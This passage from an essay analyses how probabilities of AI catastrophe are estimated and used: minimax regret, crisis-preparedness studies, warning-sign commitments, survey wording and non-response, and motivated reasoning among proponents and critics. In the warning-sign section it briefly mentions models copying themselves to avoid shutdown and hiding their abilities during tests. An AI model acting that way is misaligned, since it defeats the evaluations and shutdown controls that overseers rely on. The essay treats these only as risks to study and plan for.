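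The answer also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the loss without safeguards is 20,000 instead of 1,000, the lower threshold falls to about 0.1%, and even a probability of 0.12% is enough to justify monitoring. People who count the loss of all future generations would put the loss far higher. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward would be infinite. The government in the example no longer needs an exact probability, but it still has to decide whether the probability is above or below a threshold that depends on disputed values.

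### How probability returns

Minimax regret still has this problem, even though its calculation contains no probabilities, because someone has to decide which futures to include. If an analyst added an alien invasion that would cost 1,000 without planetary defences and 200 with them, the rule would favour building the defences even if they cost several hundred. The obvious reason to leave the invasion out is that it is too unlikely, which is a judgement about probability.

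The choice also depends on which policies are being compared. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide halt to AI development, costing 300 if AI is benign and 20 if it is dangerous. The lowest cost in the dangerous future is now 20, so the largest regret becomes 180 for monitoring and 130 for strict limits. The halt is still the worst of the three under the rule, with a largest regret of 300, but strict limits now beat monitoring. A campaigner could therefore change the recommendation by proposing a policy that nobody intends to adopt.

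Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related objection to preferring policies that do tolerably well in most futures. Counting futures treats them as equally likely, so probabilities may be coming in "via the backdoor". Having no safeguards will look robust if 900 of an analyst's 1,000 simulated futures are benign, but reckless if 500 are dangerous. Analysts can instead test each policy against a range of probabilities, as in the invented example, but they still can't choose a policy just by counting the probabilities at which it does best. In that example, monitoring is best across about 59% of the range from 0% to 100%, which doesn't mean there is a 59% chance that it is the right policy. Most of the dispute about AI catastrophe is over probabilities below 20%.

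They also point out that a rule that requires only acceptable results could allow a policy that is worse than another in every future. In 2020 they thought robust decision making was too new to have a track record of improving long-term decisions. Like the superforecasters, its supporters therefore can't yet show that their method works on questions like this one. The method is still useful for finding out which disagreements matter to a decision, even if it can't settle them.

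### Robust policies for AI

A robust policy can be a strict one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared climate policies across 100 versions of the models that economists use, and found that minimizing the maximum regret led to faster emissions cuts. The same could be true of AI if doing too little would cause much more harm than doing too much. But climate models at least contain equations linking emissions to damage, which researchers can compare with data. Nobody has similar equations linking a law about AI to the chance of losing control of it.

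Work on AI has therefore mostly focused on preparing for a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and outside experts to discuss "no-regrets" steps the American government could take against misuse of advanced AI and loss of control. Few policies are literally no-regrets, because even cheap monitoring wastes some money if AI proves benign. Rich Girven describes a more practical approach at RAND, whose staff ran 52 two-hour exercises based on nine AI crisis scenarios. Participants had to decide how to respond, and RAND used the results to look for gaps in preparation rather than to forecast which crisis would come.

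Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, explain why a government might not want to prepare only for the most likely danger. The British government ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans didn't anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. The XPT superforecasters gave human extinction from AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 per year and is above the probability cutoff. But they expected almost all of that risk to come after 2030, so an official using the two-year limit in 2022 would have left it out.

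Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. They asked which government abilities would help in each scenario, such as getting institutions to act or shutting down a deployed AI system. They compared these abilities under several rules, including one that favoured abilities useful in many scenarios without serious side effects and another based only on the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The main exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system qualified in 32%.

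If this result holds up, governments could start on some preparations before agreeing how likely each crisis is. But it comes from a pilot in which the researchers themselves rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. Every scenario also involved a crisis, so the exercise can help a government choose between preparations but can't show how much to spend on them, which still depends on how likely AI is to turn out benign.

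### Acting when a warning sign appears

The third policy in the invented example relies on a conditional commitment, a promise to take a particular action if a particular warning sign appears. Several AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards when their models develop certain dangerous abilities. Such commitments are useful because people can agree on what to do without agreeing on how soon, or whether, the sign will appear.

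The 2023 debate study shows a strength and a weakness of this idea. Suppose a government commits to strict limits if METR's testers find that a leading model can copy itself and avoid being shut down, which was one of the study's best cruxes. The sceptics thought this very unlikely by 2030, so they might accept an expensive response that they didn't expect to need. But even after such a finding, they would put the danger at only about 1%, and with the invented costs, strict limits are better than no safeguards only above about 10.5%. The sceptics would therefore want to cancel the commitment as soon as it took effect, so it would have to bind people who still thought it was unnecessary.

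People can also disagree about whether the sign has appeared. AI companies publish different thresholds, and Mengesha and colleagues say that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Commitments may also weaken in response to competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

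Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would name a trigger, a response and the resources set aside for it, and an organisation that failed to act could forfeit a bond. This would make it harder for organisations to reinterpret a promise when keeping it became difficult, but it wouldn't help if the trigger came too late.

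Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2024 essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of existential risk, it may be too late. An AI system might hide its abilities during tests, or become dangerous faster than officials can act. If the warning in the invented example fails half the time when AI is dangerous, and the government then suffers the full loss of 1,000, the average loss under monitoring in the dangerous future rises from 200 to 600. Monitoring then has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of danger is between about 5% and 15%. The worried participants put it at 20%, so they should prefer strict limits at once.

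Minimax regret requires the warning to be even more reliable. It switches to strict limits if the warning fails more than about one time in 16, or more than about one time in 400 if the loss from catastrophe is 20,000 instead of 1,000. Nobody has shown that tests of AI systems are anywhere near that reliable. A person can therefore reject all precise estimates of p(doom) and still favour strict limits because they don't trust the warning.

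Kapoor and colleagues want better warning signs, so they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. Systems that could improve their successors might leave people much less time to respond. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Repeating the test could reveal an important change, but it might miss AI systems that greatly speed up research that people still direct.

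Governments could also act on earlier, weaker signs. In the invented example, if the earlier warnings worked, monitoring would have a smaller maximum regret than strict limits until false alarms raised its cost in the benign future from 20 to 100. But the table leaves out another harm from false alarms. Mengesha warns that they damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, which makes people less likely to act on the next warning.

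## How the wording of a question changes the estimate

Survey estimates of the probability of a catastrophe depend on how the question is worded. In an experiment with college graduates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it gave participants the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

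The 1-in-X version changed both the format and the context, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. People asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, which is already a large risk of extinction. With "1 in X", they can write a million as easily as a hundred. But people can also take the lightning example as a hint that the answer should be very small.

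Neither median is a good estimate. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, and they could draw on a long fossil record. The median of 1 in 15 million is about 650 times smaller, even though it covers extinction from every cause. The participants probably had no settled probability in mind, so the question influenced their answers.

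Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports two surveys of AI researchers, that the public's estimates of the risk from AI also differed almost a millionfold. This is a good reason to ignore the 2% chance that members of the public gave for extinction caused by AI, but a weaker reason to ignore the estimates of the tournament's experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts of natural extinction show that they can use very small numbers.

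AI researchers have more mathematical training than the public but usually no practice at forecasting. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, defends their answers in the group's *FAQ*, arguing that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. This is decent evidence against a simple rounding error, but it doesn't show what researchers would have answered after reading about lightning strikes.

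### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778, or 15%, replied.

Grace and colleagues asked nearly all participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under that assumption, participants divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also answered one of several versions of a more direct question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

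| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if such machines exist | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5% | 41% |

The medians are fairly stable, but in both years the median for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances. The first outcome is a case of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the pattern resembles the conjunction fallacy, perhaps because mentioning loss of control helps people imagine how extinction could happen.

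The estimate depends even more on which average is reported than on which question is asked. In 2023 the mean answer to the general question about AI advances was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because some researchers gave very high figures. A campaigner could truthfully report that the typical researcher says 5%, that researchers say 16% on average, or that nearly half of them put the risk at 10% or more.

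Many journalists chose the 5% figure and described it as the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But none of the survey's questions asked about extinction alone. AI Impacts counts this as one of the survey's main weaknesses, because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and literal extinction may account for little of the 5%. The 5% therefore doesn't conflict with the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100.

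Grace and colleagues cite two other surveys of similar people that produced different figures. In a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences that Grace and colleagues used in 2022, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so the 36% can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

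Wording also affects answers to questions about preferences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents chose slower progress. But Grace asked what speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, not what they wanted companies or governments to do. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but these two results can't show by how much.

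### All tasks or all occupations

The largest effect of wording in these surveys is on forecast dates. About two-thirds of the participants who forecast when machines would surpass people at everything were asked about "every task", and their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

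Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced different estimates. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, participants had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would master last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task".

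Even with the same definition, the dates differed depending on how the question was asked. Some participants named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance of it happening by set years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

The answers to the risk questions look steadier than this, with every median at 5% or 10%. Small changes of wording made little difference. But these questions all asked for probabilities in much the same way, so they did not test the change of format that had such a large effect on the public's answers.

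### Who answers a survey

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. If their views differ from those of the participants, the results have non-response bias. In particular, people who fear AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paying $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and sending at least four reminders. They then looked for signs of bias in several ways:

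- They used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who responded, and women 66% as common. Most such differences had no clear link with people's forecasts.
- They checked whether people left when they reached the alarming questions. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.
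- They looked separately at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

The last check is the best evidence that committed activists didn't produce the headline figure. But a much milder bias could still have changed it. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the researchers who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for the whole group would be below 5%:

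0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%

These checks could easily miss a difference of nine or ten percentage points. The bias could also run the other way, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve, which could make the forecast dates earlier.

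Pollsters can partly correct a survey of the public by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. This is much harder with AI experts. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 of them in the United States but left the results unweighted because there are no definitive figures on the makeup of the profession. Asking people why they refuse doesn't help much either. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why, and 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI.

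A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard. Before it began, their mean answer to an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question was 50.5%. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced for more than two years since researchers answered the original. These changes may have raised the figure, but the audience's interest in the subject probably explains much of the difference.

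### The LEAP error

Survey organisers can also err by reporting the answer to one question as the answer to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the first results of LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer.

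titotal explains how the error happened. The institute wanted a question it could score, and people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. It therefore asked participants to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report then said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match it.

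A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 51% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody will. Another is sure that progress will fall between two scenarios and that 51% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both can answer 51%, even though the first thinks two opposite results are almost equally likely and the second is certain of the result. The first could also reasonably answer 100%, since that is the most likely result.

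The panel's own mistakes widen the gap. titotal imagines someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance but doesn't fully trust the panel to recognise it. If 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and 20% would choose it anyway after slower progress, the expected share is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

With the same assumptions, someone who predicted a 23% share would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

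Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the problem, and titotal helped persuade the institute to correct it. The institute now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question properly, but it's still unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading what the institute wanted. If many others did the same, the 23% mixes predicted votes with probabilities.

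Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel because it separates a stubborn person's opinion from what they expect their peers to say, and because the institute can reward accurate answers. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Both points are fair, but titotal's remedy would keep the advantages of asking about the panel. It would ask people directly for the probability of each scenario, then add a separate question that the institute can score.

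### A lower bar for catastrophe

Some alarming estimates are high mainly because they concern a less severe outcome. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

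The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years and divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each. If organisations carried on as they were, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. If governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%.

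Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith uses as a yardstick. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

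The answer format may have raised the figures too. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might put 20 on each, giving catastrophe a 20% chance. The experts' answers varied from risk to risk, so they weren't all doing this, but the format could have raised the estimates of those who were unsure.

Readers also can't combine the 24 figures into a total. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against such calculations because the risks overlap and the same event could count under several of them. They also recruited some participants through personal referrals and an open form, and let people rate only the risks they knew about, which those people may have found especially worrying. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for measuring any of them.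 It also shows that these experts expected ordinary precautions to help, since the same people estimated each risk with and without them.

### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas human researchers' had ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

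The similarity of the models' figures is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had answered separately, because the models had learned from much of the same writing, which may have included the researchers' survey, and their developers had trained them in similar ways. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore doesn't treat the answers as independent judgements. The higher figures from expensive models could reflect differences in training as easily as better insight into AI.

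The study also used only one prompt, in English, which asked for a number between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as needed. Repeating it with the lightning example and a 1-in-X answer would take little effort and would show whether the models' 10% is any more stable than the public's 5%. For now, the result mainly shows what people are likely to hear if they ask a chatbot about the risk, and they may mistake that answer for a consensus that human researchers have never reached.

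## Motivated inference and selection among proponents and critics

Each side in the dispute over AI catastrophe accuses the other of motivated inference, which is reasoning steered by what the reasoner wants to be true or gains from believing. It differs from lying because the reasoner sincerely believes the result. Careful wording can't correct an estimate biased in this way. Critics say that people who warn of disaster gain importance, funding or favourable laws from it. Those who warn reply that companies and investors profit from playing the danger down.

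### How a wish becomes a belief

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people can't believe just anything they like. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. The bias is in how they search: a student who wants to do well at university remembers more of her successes than her failures, and doesn't notice that other memories would have supported the opposite conclusion. Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, agree that preferences affect beliefs through reasoning, not simply by replacing it.

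In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no such difference. Men presumably knew as much about caffeine as women did, so the doubts of the women who consumed a lot probably came from what they stood to lose.

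In a later experiment, readers who felt threatened by a study could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones, but they rated its methods lower overall. People can therefore read closely and still be biased. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the 2023 debate study, and some worried researchers have spent years on the subject, but this effort doesn't show that either group is impartial.

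Kunda also describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each group found more fault with the study it disliked, and their views ended up further apart. But when they had read only one study and hadn't yet seen the experimenters' criticisms of it, both groups had moved towards its conclusion. People seem to need an objection before they can dismiss unwelcome evidence, and both sides of the AI dispute already have plenty of objections.

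Even the use of base rates can depend on what people want. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run accident was green, and participants are also told how likely any taxi is to be green. Most ignore that base rate. When experimenters asked participants to answer as the green taxi company's lawyer, they used the base rate, and when it was low they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the taxi was green. Kunda cautions that playing a lawyer may just have made them think harder. Still, the answers that base rates give could be why sceptics of AI catastrophe are fond of them and worried people are impatient with them.

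### Why motives are hard to detect

Even without motivated reasoning, two people can react differently to the same evidence because they started with different beliefs. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves a strong version of this. In its model, people want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. Every such person has an impartial counterpart, with a different starting belief, who would hold exactly the same beliefs whatever evidence they both saw.

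Suppose Ann starts with odds of 1 to 99 that AI will cause a catastrophe. She wants her work on AI safety to matter, so she always ends up with odds ten times too high. Ben has no such wish and starts at 10 to 99. If both use Bayes' rule to update on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, both arrive at 50 to 99, or about 34%. They would also agree after any other evidence, so nobody could identify the motivated one by watching them react.

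Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe a similar difficulty with American opinion on climate change. People who reject a scientific report may be defending their political views, or they may sincerely distrust the scientists. The XPT presents the same difficulty. Its organisers suspected that participants were looking for evidence to confirm their views, but sincere disagreement about how far to trust long arguments could equally explain why the participants' forecasts stayed apart.

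Experimenters can partly avoid the problem by sending people messages from which an impartial person would learn nothing, then checking whether those people shift towards the answer they like. But such experiments usually need questions whose answers the experimenter knows, which rules out questions about human extinction. In *Discover*'s "What is Motivated Reasoning?", the legal scholar Dan Kahan warns that people's own motivated reasoning may lead them to notice it only in those who disagree with them.

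### Selection without dishonesty

The average view in a group can also be biased even when every member reasons impartially. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer science graduates think AI could well destroy humanity. If 30% of those 100 and 2% of the other 900 go into AI safety research, the field gains 30 worried people and 18 others. About 63% of its new members are worried, compared with 10% of all the graduates, although nobody has changed their mind. Funders and journalists can widen the gap by favouring people whose views they already share or find exciting.

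In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection inflates estimates of AI risk in several communities. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear it will do so for the worse. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. They also suspect that worry about AI draws people into forecasting. If so, it hasn't had much effect on the XPT's superforecasters, whose estimates were low.

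Selection also makes the people who build and invest in advanced AI more optimistic as a group, because those who think it would probably kill everyone have a strong reason to do neither. But selection can favor accurate views too. If the evidence for a danger is good, people who have examined it will be more likely than others to make a career of preventing it. We would expect a field devoted to preventing a danger to be full of worried people whether the evidence persuaded them or they joined because they were already worried, so their average opinion is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

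### Selection among arguments

Readers who belong to neither side can be misled in a similar way by the arguments available to them, even if each argument is sound and they weigh it correctly. Suppose there are 20 possible arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and 20 that it won't, all independent, and each changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who heard all 40 would end up where they began. But if worried people search harder, they might find 12 of theirs while sceptics find only 4. The eight extra arguments would multiply the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26, so a reader who began at 1% and heard all 16 would end up at about 21%.

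The distortion shrinks as both sides run out of new arguments to find. If worried people had found 19 arguments and sceptics 15, the same reader would end up at about 5%. People have argued about AI risk for decades, so many new arguments probably repeat old ones. Readers can also look for missing objections themselves. Treating the arguments as independent, as the example does, exaggerates the distortion, because several may support the same step.

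Even when a reader gives both sides equal time, one side's arguments may be better developed. Someone writing a short article against AI doom looks for an objection that sounds good, while a full-time safety researcher may spend years refining a single argument. The best objections may therefore remain undiscovered, which is a reason for the reader to move partway back towards their starting estimate. It is hard to judge how far, because AI companies also have large budgets and good commercial reasons to look for evidence that their products are safe.

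### Accusations against people who warn

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself. Sacks argued that big companies could absorb the fixed costs but that makers of small custom models couldn't, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

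This argument has some merit. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. If complying with a law cost every company a hypothetical $20 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 40%.

Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in an August post on X, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. For example, Anthropic supported a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. That would spare the small company in the example, though a company just above the threshold would still spend 4% of its revenue. Exemptions also have a drawback, since safety advocates worry about small models that people can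 download and alter. Readers can therefore test Sacks's charge by checking which companies would pay under the proposed law, without knowing what Amodei wants.

Others go further and use Amodei's interests to cast doubt on the danger. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argued that Amodei's financial stake was a reason to be sceptical of his motives. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his work on AI risks to 2016, well before Anthropic existed. This counts against the idea that he invented the danger to help the company, though his stake could still affect which remedies he prefers.

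Some people who fear AI accuse Amodei of nearly the opposite. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* accuses Anthropic's founders of speeding up dangerous technology, and notes that Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all put the risk at roughly 10% to 25% but kept building AI. Amodei replies that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. That may well be true, but it's also the conclusion a worried person running an AI company would most like to reach.

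### Accusations against critics and developers

The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Someone who wants companies to be free to build has an obvious reason to find the danger overblown. Kahn reports that Gavin Baker, an investor who criticised Amodei in August 2026, worried that negative talk was making business difficult for AI companies and encouraging opposition to data centres. In September, Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

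They answer that regulation has dangers of its own. Sacks fears that it would concentrate a powerful technology in a few hands and hold America back against China. Kahn disputes how much regulation reduces competition, pointing out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the many rules they follow. But he concedes that large chains probably find compliance easier. As with Amodei's proposals, people can examine both claims without deciding whose motives are purer.

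Critics without money in AI may want to seem sober. A professor risks looking foolish to colleagues by predicting human extinction, but usually not by calling the idea science fiction. Believing that one's children will have an ordinary future is also comforting. Kunda cites a 1965 study in which smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the American government's report on the dangers of smoking, although they may already have believed smoking was safer. Academic critics can reply that alarming predictions attract far more attention than calm ones, so an ambitious professor could have a motive to make either kind.

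Money may not be the most important motive on either side. Kahan argues in Discover that economic interests explain poorly who believes what about climate change, and that research on political disputes focuses more on people's wish to stay in good standing with their group. This fits the 2023 debate study, in which both sides expected to learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Deferring to peers isn't necessarily biased, since they may know something. But if each member waits for the others to change their minds first, a group can hold on to an opinion that few of its members have checked.

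### Familiarity and concern

Proponents sometimes offer a kinder explanation, that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts rated how well they knew various ideas in AI safety and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

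About 63% of the experts had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Views differed more by familiarity with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

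Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But worry could equally lead people to read about AI safety, or people could learn the vocabulary after joining a community that already believed in the danger. Knowing a theory's terms also isn't evidence that the theory is true. People who can explain what "Mercury in retrograde" means, for example, are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology.

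The makeup of the sample could produce much of the correlation by itself. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. Suppose that among 100 other experts, 40 are worried and 20 know the term, with no connection between the two. If ten safety researchers join them, all of whom are worried and know the term, then 18 of the 30 people who know it are worried, or 60%, compared with 40% of those who don't. Learning the term has made nobody in this example more worried, yet the correlation is about 0.18, close in strength to the one Field found.

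Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause and effect. Each participant read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the warnings had any effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes' reading is not the same as knowing a subject. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments.

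About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, so the survey also has the non-response problem of larger ones. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could just as easily say that they worried because they didn't know how AI systems work, but that correlation would be equally weak evidence.

### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

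The smokers in the 1965 study had a motive to doubt that smoking was dangerous, but it was medical evidence that proved them wrong. Rejecting a claim because of why someone believes it is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In the AI dispute, both sides have motives, so this reasoning would reject both sides' claims. But if one side says that a catastrophe will happen and the other says it won't, their claims can't both be false.

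Motives matter when people rely on someone's word. Suppose the head of an AI company would warn the public 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and raises a listener's probability of danger from 5% to about 7%. If an independent scientist would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 6% of the time if it weren't, the ratio would be 10, and the same listener would move from 5% to about 34%. A warning that is equally likely either way provides no evidence. It would be evidence of safety only if it were more likely when there was no danger.

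When people can check an argument for themselves, it matters much less who makes it. Carlsmith's six premises would be just as strong or weak if an investor had written them. An author's motives are mainly a reason to look for what the argument leaves out.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make serious harm from AI more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race. He concludes that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, so the public shouldn't rely on the industry to restrain itself. Karpf's use of Amodei's motives is sensible because his argument concerns who should have power and doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary.

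### Testing for one-sided reasoning

People can't observe a motive directly, but they can look for the faults in reasoning it tends to produce. These faults make the reasoning less reliable whatever caused them.

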